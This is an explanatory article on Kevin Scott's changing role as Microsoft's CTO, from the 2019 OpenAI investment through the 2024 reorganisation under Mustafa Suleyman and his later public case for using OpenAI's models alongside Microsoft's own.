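# Kevin Scott's role at Microsoft after Mustafa Suleyman's arrival in 2024

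## Kevin Scott's work at Microsoft before March 2024

Kevin Scott is an American engineer and executive who became Microsoft's chief technology officer (CTO) in January 2017 and still held the title in May 2026. He and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, drove the company's 2019 decision to invest in OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, and by 2023 Scott managed that partnership. His job had already changed a good deal by March 2024, when Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, to run a new division, Microsoft AI.

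By early 2024, Microsoft relied on OpenAI for frontier models and built small language models itself. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes huge amounts of computing power, and newer models surpass it within about a year. A small language model, such as those in Microsoft's Phi family, is a text model compact enough to run cheaply or on a personal device.

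### From LinkedIn to the AI portfolio

Scott came to Microsoft through its $26 billion acquisition of the professional network LinkedIn in December 2016. He ran LinkedIn's infrastructure, and before that he had led engineering at the mobile advertising company AdMob and worked twice at Google. Semafor's May 2023 profile, *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, reports that he grew up poor in a small Virginia town and completed most of a doctorate in computer science. Semafor considered him, on paper, an unlikely candidate to put Microsoft ahead in AI.

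Microsoft announced the appointment on 24 January 2017 (Microsoft, 2017). Scott would drive "strategic, cross-company initiatives", report to Nadella, join the senior leadership team and keep his LinkedIn post. The company described the role as newly created, but Darrow (2017) pointed out in *Microsoft Tapped This Exec To Help its $26 Billion LinkedIn Bet* that Ray Ozzie and Nathan Myhrvold had both held the title before. Microsoft also had several dozen other CTOs across its business units and subsidiaries. Scott stood out because he reported to Nadella, while the business units' CTOs reported to the heads of their units.

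Nadella told staff that Scott's first task was to get LinkedIn working with Office 365 and with Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and accounting teams. Nothing in the announcement concerned AI. Harry Shum was responsible for AI as head of a separate division, the AI and Research group, which Nadella had formed in 2016 and which grew from 5,000 to 8,000 people in its first year.

Scott took over that division in November 2019, as Shum was leaving the company. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Scott assumed Shum's responsibilities immediately while keeping his existing work. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft AI and Research Group EVP Harry Shum is leaving the company*, Shum had driven Microsoft's overall AI strategy and led Microsoft Research and product groups including the search engine Bing.

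By May 2023 Scott was CTO and executive vice president of AI. That month, the host of the podcast *Decoder* introduced an interview with him by saying that he managed the OpenAI partnership and controlled "the entire GPU budget at Microsoft", according to the show notes in Global Player's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on AI copilots, disagreeing with OpenAI*. GPUs are the processors on which companies train and run AI models, so if the host was right, Scott had a say over every Microsoft team that wanted to do either at scale.

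Scott took formal charge of AI four months after the OpenAI deal. When he argued for that deal, a colleague ran the AI organisation, and neither of them had admired OpenAI at first.

### The doubts of 2018

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It first ran its experiments on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft won its business in 2016 by selling it $60 million worth of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes Altman's August 2017 request for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices. OpenAI wanted to train a system that could beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, and Altman conceded that it could pay for only some of the computing. Jason Zander, who worked out the figures for Microsoft's cloud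 business, told Nadella that the cost ruled the idea out.

Microsoft's executives argued over the relationship with OpenAI until January 2018. Scott was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people across most intellectual work), according to emails reproduced in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He also wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning as an interchangeable supplier of chips. Microsoft was getting neither the underlying technology nor much publicity in return. Shum had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no breakthrough coming either.

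But refusing was risky too. Scott warned that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left, and OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very fast. GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from the later lawsuit, quotes his conclusion about the value of OpenAI's goodwill: "Not sure that alone is worth what they're asking." So in January 2018 Scott was mostly worried about Azure's reputation. Zander added a worse possibility, that OpenAI might take a big innovation to a competitor.

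On 7 March 2018, after learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, Scott sent Nadella and others an email that later came up in court. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote. He said he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Musk had been one of those donors, giving $38 million. He sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for turning a charity into a business, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. His lawyers used Scott's email to argue that Microsoft had gone ahead even though its CTO had raised the problem.

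Scott gave his answer under oath in Oakland, California, on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony. GeekWire followed the hearing on the court's audio stream. Scott said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching to Microsoft, not raising a larger question about its mission. Both companies were behind Google in AI, OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he feared that the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board.

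This is plausible, since a former LinkedIn executive would naturally think of Hoffman first. But it fits poorly with Scott's 2018 email, which referred to "donors" in the plural and to what they would have funded "ideologically", an odd word for a narrow question about standing. Musk's lawyer also challenged Scott's testimony that, when he wrote the email, he had no understanding of whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. The lawyer produced an earlier message in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly", and Scott confirmed that he had received it. Asked whether Microsoft had checked the deal against nonprofit law, Scott said he did not know because others had handled the legal work.

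The court did not decide whose reading was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The finding also covered the claim against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

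GeekWire also cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support its case. They are still the best evidence of what Scott thought at the time, because he wrote them for colleagues years before anyone knew how the bet would turn out.

### The first billion

Scott testified that he got the answer to his question about the donors later in 2018, over dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned that Hoffman was himself investing in OpenAI's new for-profit entity and joining the nonprofit's board. Altman was leaving the startup incubator Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time and was raising $500 million. The new entity would be a "capped profit" company, with a fixed limit on investors' returns. Scott found the structure "surprising and interesting".

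The dinner removed an objection, but Microsoft's reason for wanting to spend a billion dollars had more to do with Google.

On 12 June 2019 Scott sent a long email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. It became public on 30 April 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as Business Insider (2024) reported. In the exchange, released as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott began by admitting that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (another Google laboratory) while they were competing over "game-playing stunts", and that this "was a mistake". He had started to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he "got very, very worried".

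Scott's main example was Google's language model BERT. Microsoft had the template for the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), but took about six months to train it because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, so Scott reckoned it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones.

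Scott wrote that Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's automatic completion of sentences was "getting scarily good". He said Microsoft had very smart people in Bing, vision and speech, but the core deep-learning teams in those groups were very small and their ambitions had been constrained. He wrote that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

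Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". The public copy is heavily redacted, with two of its four pages blank. The visible text describes Microsoft's weakness, but any argument that OpenAI was the right solution is redacted. Only the subject line and Nadella's reply link the email to OpenAI.

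Scott did make that argument in another document from the same month, a confidential memo in which he and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. The memo became an exhibit in the Musk case. Scott warned that Google was ahead because of the systems it had built for training models, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. If Microsoft tried to catch up alone, he wrote, "gaps in experience and talent" would make the effort "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer that would push the platform hard enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft needed to build. Google had that advantage over Microsoft.

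This last point nearly reverses Scott's position of January 2018, when he objected to OpenAI's demand for GPUs because it brought Microsoft nothing in particular. Now that demand was a large part of the attraction. The terms had also improved. For its $1 billion, with an option on a second, Microsoft got exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology.

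Scott told much the same story in a May 2024 interview with the newsletter Stratechery. He said Microsoft had been spending a substantial amount on AI and had a huge number of people working on it, but the effort was "really diffused across a bunch of different things". By the time of the first OpenAI deal there were "two or three options", and he and Nadella judged that partnering would be the fastest. The 2019 documents support his account, including the small, scattered teams, although an executive has every reason to make a successful bet sound orderly in hindsight.

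Not everyone at Microsoft agreed. Nadella recalled in a deposition that Gates wanted the company "to just do our own". Nadella testified that he and Scott eventually drove the decision. They had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models, was more promising than the alternatives. Hood went along with the decision, aware that profits would be capped. She wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, so it was hardly "terribly constraining", and that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure.

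### November 2023

Microsoft announced the deal in July 2019. Within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total commitments to $13 billion. According to the deposition and notes of Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, Altman told staff in 2022 that Nadella and Scott expected $100 million in revenue before the next investment. Because this is Murati's account of what Altman said, it is better evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed than of what Scott said.

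The weakness of the arrangement became plain on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board and no part in the decision. Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

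Scott's role over the next few days gives a fair idea of his standing. On the Sunday morning he emailed Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with Nadella and Hood among the recipients, offering a timeline and "our best understanding of what was going on". Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the opening of the email. Scott's explanation began with Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had been increasingly at odds with Altman.

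Microsoft meanwhile prepared a subsidiary that could take in OpenAI's staff, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. On 21 November, Nadella and Scott texted with Altman about who might sit on a new OpenAI board. Scott gave one candidate a "strong no", then a "strong strong no". He joked that he could quit for six months and do it himself. Altman was back in charge of OpenAI that night.

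According to Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, the crisis left Nadella shaken, and he concluded that he needed to hedge his bets. Kahn calls Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired four months later, "Plan B". Kahn attributes Nadella's state of mind to unnamed people familiar with his thinking, and the article appeared two and a half years after the event, when the sequence may have looked neater than it had felt at the time. Still, the motive is easy to believe. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave and join a competitor, which was a real possibility for five days.

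It is harder to establish what Scott thought of hedging against the partnership he had argued for and then managed. Kahn's article does not mention him.

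## The March 2024 reorganisation and who was given what

When Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft on 19 March 2024, Scott kept both his titles, CTO and executive vice president of AI, but lost a team that was building language models. The main evidence for how responsibilities were divided is the memo Satya Nadella sent to staff that day, which much of the press coverage paraphrased.

### Nadella's memo

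In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella announced a new organisation, Microsoft AI, for "advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, which have separate consumer and business versions. Suleyman became EVP and chief executive of Microsoft AI, joined the senior leadership team and reported to Nadella. Karén Simonyan, who had co-founded the startup Inflection AI with Suleyman, became chief scientist under him. Several other Inflection employees also joined Microsoft.

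Nadella had told Altman about the hires the day before. In the memo's next paragraph he offered reassurance about OpenAI, calling it Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership". He said Microsoft would keep building infrastructure for OpenAI's models, including custom chips, and its own products on those models.

Nadella then moved two existing teams to Suleyman. Mikhail Parakhin's team ran Copilot, Bing and the Edge browser, and Misha Bilenko's GenAI team built small language models. Bass (2024) pointed out in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* that this put Microsoft's consumer AI work under one leader for the first time.

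Nadella turned to Scott only after that. Scott would remain responsible for "all-up AI strategy" (Microsoft jargon for overall strategy), including all decisions about system architecture, partnerships and "cross-company orchestration", or coordinating AI work across divisions. Nadella called Scott "the first person I leaned on" in turning Microsoft into an AI-first company, and said he would continue to lean on him.

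Rajesh Jha, the executive vice president in charge of Experiences & Devices, kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant for Microsoft's office software. Nadella wrote that there were no other changes to the senior leadership team.

Nadella did not say whom Scott and Jha reported to, but that last remark implies that both sat on the senior leadership team. Its members reported to the chief executive, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft’s AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella’s Leadership Team* (2026). Nadella also left out Parakhin's and Bilenko's titles. Parakhin was chief executive of advertising and web services, according to CRN's *Microsoft Moves More Leaders Around After Suleyman AI CEO Hiring*, and Bilenko was a corporate vice president, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI is expensive, and Microsoft needs to cut costs*.

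| Executive | Title | Teams or remit | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | EVP and CEO, Microsoft AI | Consumer Copilot, Bing, Edge, GenAI | Nadella |
| Karén Simonyan | Chief scientist, Microsoft AI | No team named | Suleyman |
| Mikhail Parakhin | CEO, advertising and web services | Copilot, Bing, Edge | Suleyman (within a week, Scott) |
| Misha Bilenko | Corporate vice president | GenAI | Suleyman (previously Scott) |
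| Rajesh Jha | EVP, Experiences & Devices | Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Nadella (implied) |
| Kevin Scott | CTO and EVP of AI | AI strategy, system architecture, partnerships, cross-company orchestration | Nadella (implied) |

### Strategy and command

Suleyman's new job gave him a staff and the powers of a product division head, who can set a team's priorities, hire and promote, and decide when something ships. Scott's remit, as Nadella worded it, covered questions that crossed divisions: what systems Microsoft would build on, which outside companies it would work with, and whether one division's AI plans made sense alongside another's. An executive in that role depends on engineers who report to someone else to carry out the decisions. If their boss disagrees, someone more senior has to settle the dispute.

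Scott was EVP of AI, but Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reported to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and not to Scott, so nobody below Nadella could settle a disagreement between the two.

How much the reorganisation weakened Scott depends on who controlled the computing power, which Nadella did not mention. If Scott held the whole GPU budget, as the host of *Decoder* had said in 2023, he could speed up or stall Suleyman's projects without managing anyone in Microsoft AI. If he did not, his authority over strategy rested mostly on persuasion and Nadella's backing. The phrase "all system architecture decisions" might include allocating chips or refer only to technical design.

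Copilot was also divided a little oddly, with Suleyman building the consumer version and Jha the main business version under the same brand. Nadella told Jha to partner with Suleyman and gave Scott no named part in the work, though it looks like an obvious case for cross-company orchestration.

Nadella gave neither Scott nor Suleyman the job of reviewing models for safety before release. His only reference to safety is a closing line about bringing AI to everyone "safely and responsibly". Bass reported that a Microsoft engineer had written that month to the board, lawmakers and the Federal Trade Commission, warning that the company was doing too little to stop its image generator from producing abusive and violent content.

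Safety review took place elsewhere in the company. In October 2023 Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, under processes set up in 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a frontier model that reached one would go to the board before its first release or its use in a product. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Natasha Crampton signed the introduction to the company's first transparency report on responsible AI, published in May 2024. But Microsoft had designed the joint board around OpenAI's models, and Nadella did not explain who would review a large model that Suleyman's division trained by itself.

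### The team that left Scott

Bilenko's GenAI team was about two months old when it moved. The Information first reported its creation in January 2024, citing two people with direct knowledge. The team was set up to develop conversational AI that needed less computing power than OpenAI's, and Microsoft had transferred several top developers to it from its research group.

The small-models team reported to Scott. The Decoder and Techzine's *Microsoft deviates from OpenAI with new team for small AI models* both reported this, but they were summarising The Information and so amount to one source. Windows Central's *Microsoft forms advanced AI team dedicated to developing OpenAI-like models* provides some further support. Its editors had first written that the team was part of Azure, but added a correction on 25 January stating that it was not and that it would report directly to Scott.

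One of the developers who moved was Sébastien Bubeck, who had worked on Phi-2, then Microsoft's flagship small model. Microsoft Research (2024) listed him as "VP, Microsoft GenAI" at an event on 30 January. So when Nadella reassigned the team in March, Scott lost direct charge of some of the people who had made Microsoft's best-known small models.

The team building small models may have moved to Suleyman for practical reasons. According to The Decoder, Microsoft wanted these models partly to answer simple queries in Bing and the Windows version of Copilot, where running a model such as GPT-4 was needlessly expensive. Suleyman was taking over Bing and the consumer Copilot, so it made sense for the team to go with them. The Decoder also mentioned a separate group, the Turing team, which developed larger language models for Copilot products. Nadella did not specify in his memo where that team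 belonged.

### The Inflection deal

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees without buying the company. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. Its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be emotionally supportive and had a million daily users, but Suleyman told Bass that the startup had not found an effective business model.

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, largely to license its software, according to a person familiar with the transaction cited in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post, divided the sum into $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for a waiver of legal rights over the mass hiring. The licence let Microsoft offer Inflection's models on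 Azure. Inflection used the fee to pay back investors, some of whom would get 1.5 times their money, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*.

All these figures come from anonymous sources, but an official investigation confirmed the structure of the deal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked into whether the hiring amounted to a merger. In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), officials listed five agreements and blacked out the sums:

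- offers of jobs to Inflection's employees
- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property
- a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring
- a larger line of credit for Inflection
- temporary engineering help for Inflection from its own former staff

Microsoft told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that the former Inflection employees worked exclusively on Microsoft AI projects "centred on Copilot". The CMA accepted that they were working on Copilot but concluded that they were also continuing Inflection's consumer AI plans at Microsoft. In its view, Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop chatbots and foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots run on.

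Microsoft and the CMA each had a reason to describe the work as they did. Microsoft argued that it had only hired some people, which would have put the deal outside the CMA's powers, while the CMA needed to find that part of a business had continued under a new owner. The CMA did find this, but it cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

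Both descriptions are of consumer products, and neither assigns the new staff to Scott's areas of company-wide strategy or relations with OpenAI. Suleyman gave a similar account in March, telling Bass that the world already had a number of cutting-edge models and that "the real challenge" was turning them into products. In the same article, Nadella stressed post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. But the CMA's finding about foundation models suggests a possible overlap, since people who can build such models might eventually reduce Microsoft's need for the OpenAI partnership that Scott managed. By May, reporters had learned that Suleyman's division was training its own large model, MAI-1.

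### Parakhin's move

Parakhin's place under Suleyman lasted less than a week. According to Warren's *How a Windows shake-up could position Microsoft to capitalize on AI PCs*, he had run an organisation of more than 10,000 people. He also held the title of chief executive, and under the new arrangement he would have reported to Suleyman, another chief executive, who reported to Microsoft's chief executive.

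On 25 March, Jha told staff that Parakhin had "decided to explore new roles" and would report to Scott while helping with the handover. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Bing Chief Exiting Role After Suleyman Named AI Leader* (2024) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the interim arrangement. The technology journalist Paul Thurrott wrote more bluntly in *Mikhail Parakhin Steps Aside in the Wake of Microsoft AI Reorg* that Parakhin had "declined his demotion".

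That is very likely what happened, given the timing, but none of these accounts quotes Parakhin. However, Warren reported that some people were frustrated with how Parakhin managed the organisation, and Bloomberg had reported that Nadella was growing impatient with his team. Nadella may not have tried very hard to keep him in place.

Parakhin reported to Scott temporarily, but Scott took over none of Parakhin's teams. Jordi Ribas took over search and maps, Rukmini Iyer took over advertising, and both reported to Suleyman, according to the memo that CRN obtained. Parakhin's Windows engineers went to Pavan Davuluri, who reported to Jha. Scott was probably a convenient choice as interim boss because he was senior enough for Parakhin to report to and had no stake in how the others divided up Parakhin's organisation.

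### Whether Scott was pushed aside

In his article on Parakhin, Thurrott described Scott as another AI leader who had been "somewhat pushed aside". A week earlier, in *Microsoft Creates New Microsoft AI Organization, Led by Outsiders*, he had written that Scott would remain responsible for Microsoft's overall AI strategy. Scott's job had not changed between the two articles, and Thurrott cited no source for the new description. It was his interpretation of the same memo, perhaps influenced by Parakhin's exit.

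Scott lost the GenAI team, and Suleyman, who had "AI" in his title, joined him on the senior leadership team. Public attention shifted too. Warren called Scott "the previous face of Microsoft's AI efforts", and Bass's long report on the day of the announcement did not mention him. But a company's most visible AI executive does not necessarily have the most authority, and Suleyman, a well-known founder with consumer products to promote, was bound to attract more coverage.

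The memo itself suggests the opposite, since Nadella gave Scott responsibility for AI strategy across the whole company and confined Suleyman to consumer products and research. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, reported that Scott would continue to lead the company's AI strategy, but this adds little because its reporters were restating the memo. Nadella's praise is also weak evidence, because a chief executive who has just hired a star from outside has good reason to praise the people already there.

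Scott himself gave better evidence six months later, at an investor conference on 10 September 2024 (transcript in Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology*, 2024). The interviewer, Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs, mentioned that Microsoft had its own AI chief executive as well as OpenAI. "We do," Scott replied, and without naming Suleyman he went on to talk about Microsoft's researchers, who had worked on AI since the 1990s. He said he had been an intern at Microsoft Research in 2001 and added, "Microsoft Research reports to me now".

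Scott was describing his own importance to investors, but his claim was a simple one about the organisation chart, and Microsoft published it on its website. It also means that Scott had staff as well as a strategic role. In the autumn of 2023, The Decoder had put the number of Microsoft's researchers at 1,500, led by Peter Lee.

Scott had quite possibly been in charge of Microsoft Research since 2019, when he took over the responsibilities of Harry Shum, who had led it until then. His "now" was a contrast with his internship 23 years earlier. Nadella did not mention Microsoft Research in his memo, and he wrote that organisations he had not named would stay as they were. Microsoft Research should therefore not be treated as compensation for what Scott lost in March.

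Scott also told the conference that people "inside of my team" were building Phi. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer of Bubeck's team to Suleyman in March. Perhaps Microsoft had split the work on Phi between the two organisations from the start, or some of it had come back to Scott by September. Either way, Suleyman had not taken over all of Microsoft's model-building.

"Somewhat pushed aside" therefore fairly describes Scott's place in consumer AI and in the headlines, but it goes too far as a description of his standing in the company, at least for 2024, when he still had the strategy role, the partnerships and a large research organisation.

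## Scott's public case for using OpenAI's models and building Microsoft's own

Seven weeks after the reorganisation, Scott had to explain in public why Microsoft was training its own large model while relying on OpenAI. He gave much the same explanation for the next year: OpenAI would train the frontier models, Microsoft would build the computers and a range of other models, and Microsoft's products would use both companies' models. He did not mention a contract that, according to Suleyman, gave Microsoft little choice.

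### The MAI-1 report and the LinkedIn reply

In May 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft was training a model, known internally as MAI-1, large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Meet MAI-1*, Holmes called it the first such effort since Microsoft invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI. Suleyman oversaw the work. MAI-1 was Microsoft's own model, not one carried over from Inflection, though it might build on Inflection's training data and other technology.

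According to The Decoder's *Microsoft allegedly developing MAI-1, a competing model to OpenAI's GPT-4* (2024), which summarised the report, MAI-1 would have around 500 billion parameters, compared with a little over 400 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and reportedly about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Microsoft had reserved a large cluster of Nvidia GPUs and gathered training data that included text written by GPT-4. It had not yet decided what to use MAI-1 for, which would depend on how well the model performed.

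Scott answered on LinkedIn, "I'm not sure why this is news." ITPro's *Microsoft is building a new AI model* quotes much of the rest of his post. He wrote that Microsoft built big supercomputers, OpenAI used them to train "frontier-defining models", and both companies then offered those models in their products and services. "We rather like this arrangement," he added. Each supercomputer was a lot bigger than the last, and he expected the pattern to continue "well into the future".

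Later that month, at Microsoft's Build conference, Scott compared the sizes of Microsoft's supercomputers to those of sea animals. The one that trained GPT-4, delivered in 2022, was "about as big as an orca", according to Lockwood in *Microsoft supercomputers*. Scott compared its predecessor to a shark and its successor to a blue whale.

Scott discussed Microsoft's own models last. He wrote that the company had been building them for years, and gave Turing, MAI and Phi as examples. He added that its product teams "on occasion" needed custom work, which could mean training a model from scratch or fine-tuning someone else's.

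Scott confirmed that MAI existed and presented it as routine. In the passages that ITPro and The Decoder reproduced, he neither disputed the figure of 500 billion parameters nor mentioned Suleyman. But "on occasion" is an odd way to describe a project with its own large GPU cluster and a division head in charge, and listing MAI next to Phi made it sound smaller than The Information had reported. ITPro thought he was trying to downplay the story, and he probably was, since he managed the OpenAI partnership and had good reason to reassure OpenAI.

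### Partners and platforms

Scott made the argument at greater length in May 2024, in the second half of Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*. The interviewer asked about the risk of depending on a company Microsoft did not control, and how stressful November 2023 had been. Scott admitted it had been stressful, but said Microsoft had a good record of building complicated things with partners. The personal computer had needed Intel's processors, Nvidia's graphics cards and an industry of manufacturers, and Azure needed companies such as Databricks and Snowflake, which also ran on rival clouds. He said that doing everything yourself on platforms of that size is "just too hard".

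Nadella, interviewed separately that week, also compared OpenAI to Intel. He added that a company that makes every layer of its technology itself does very well until one stops being competitive.

The comparison with Intel is weaker than they made it sound. Intel supplied the chips for Windows PCs and had little reason to sell its own version of Windows. But OpenAI was pitching its models to the same business customers that Microsoft was selling Copilot to, as Kahn reported. Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its 2024 annual report, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model*. Nadella conceded to Stratechery that both companies built apps and that there would be competition.

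Scott also argued that AI was too expensive to "let a thousand flowers bloom" and that a company had to be disciplined about where it put its money. He had favoured the OpenAI deal over Microsoft's scattered projects in 2019 for this reason. The same reasoning is a decent argument against MAI-1, since it meant paying for a second large training effort instead of concentrating on one.

Scott's best argument for using OpenAI's models while building Microsoft's own was that they did different jobs. He told an interviewer that Phi was not "replacing anything" and worked well in combination with what Microsoft already had. Developers had also used a frontier model to generate some of Phi's training data, so it benefited directly when frontier models improved.

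Phi's history fits this account only partly. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, drawing on The Information, traces Phi to the failure of Arrakis, an OpenAI model that was supposed to make it cheaper for Microsoft to run OpenAI's technology in products such as the Bing chatbot. Microsoft then began developing cheaper models itself, including Phi. Phi was therefore a substitute for a cheaper model Microsoft had hoped to get from OpenAI, but it did not replace OpenAI's best models.

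The interviewer also asked whether models would become interchangeable, so that Office could run on another company's model if necessary. Scott did not answer directly. He said access to a frontier model was "table stakes" for any modern AI cloud or application, and praised OpenAI's work on such models. By that standard, Microsoft needed access to a frontier model, but not necessarily one from OpenAI or one it had trained itself.

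### How a copilot divides its requests

At the Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September 2024, Scott explained how Microsoft's developers combined large and small models in a copilot. A frontier model did "the bulk of the interesting work", and several smaller models ran alongside it. An orchestration layer, software between the user and the models, routed each request to the appropriate model.

Suppose someone asks a copilot to shorten an email and then to find the flaws in a 40-page contract. A small model can probably shorten the email as well as a large one, so the orchestration layer sends that request to the small model. It sends the contract to the frontier model because a small model is likely to miss some of the flaws.

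A model uses its parameters to calculate each word of an answer, so a smaller model needs less computing power. As an invented example, suppose the large model costs 10 cents a request and takes four seconds, while the small one costs half a cent and takes one second. If the software can send 60% of requests to the small model, the average cost falls from 10 cents to 4.3 and the average wait from 4 seconds to 2.2. The saving depends on good routing, because a request that the small model gets wrong and the copilot has to retry with the large one costs 10.5 cents and takes five seconds.

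Another reason Scott gave for small models was that some tasks have to run on the user's device because calling a large model in the cloud is impractical for the application. He had told Stratechery that as much AI work as possible should happen on the device, and that the cloud should take over only when the device ran out of capability or capacity.

The example strongly supports owning small models as well as having access to a frontier model. It gives weaker support for MAI-1, which at 500 billion parameters was far too big for a phone and too expensive for trivial requests. But if GPT-4 really had 1.8 trillion parameters, MAI-1 was less than a third of its size and might have handled many ordinary Copilot requests more cheaply. Scott did not make this argument, and according to The Information's source, Microsoft had not decided what MAI-1 was for.

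Kash Rangan, the interviewer, then asked how dependent Microsoft's AI strategy was on OpenAI. Scott called the partnership one of the most consequential Microsoft had ever had, and said the company did not think of itself as "super dependent". He said two capable companies were sharing a job too big for either. He described much of Microsoft's own AI work as "very complementary" to OpenAI's and said it would continue because there were so many problems to solve.

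This diplomatic answer did not tell investors what Microsoft would do if OpenAI's models became unavailable or fell behind. Scott came closer to explaining his real preference at the end of the session. He said that early in the partnership, Microsoft teams spent their time tuning GPT-3 to be 3% better on some benchmark and a little cheaper, and then GPT-4 made that work pointless. He wanted teams to build ambitious products on the newest frontier model rather than compete with last year's.

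### What Scott said in 2025 and 2026

By the spring of 2025, Microsoft's own models looked like more of a challenge to OpenAI. In March, The Information reported that Suleyman's division had trained a family of MAI models that did nearly as well on standard benchmarks as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Microsoft readies in-house AI models to rival OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) described them as much larger than Phi. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in Fortune's *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (2025), said the company was using "a mix of models" from OpenAI, Microsoft AI and open-source developers.

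According to the summary in *Microsoft’s AI unit aims for self-sufficiency, develops new models*, The Information also described Suleyman's job as both maintaining the partnership with OpenAI and making Microsoft less reliant on it. Maintaining the partnership overlapped with the responsibility for partnerships that Nadella's memo had given Scott. The goal of relying less on OpenAI went further than anything Scott had said in public, where he spoke of models that complemented OpenAI's.

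Scott gave the same account in May 2025, when Nilay Patel of The Verge interviewed him for *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI can save the web*. He said he still spent "a huge amount" of his time on OpenAI. The joint work included designing computing systems, optimising models and running the Deployment Safety Board. Patel suggested that Scott now talked about OpenAI more as a big customer than as a technology partner. Scott replied that OpenAI was both, and returned to his 2019 argument about demanding workloads, saying that the more successful ChatGPT became, the better Azure got.

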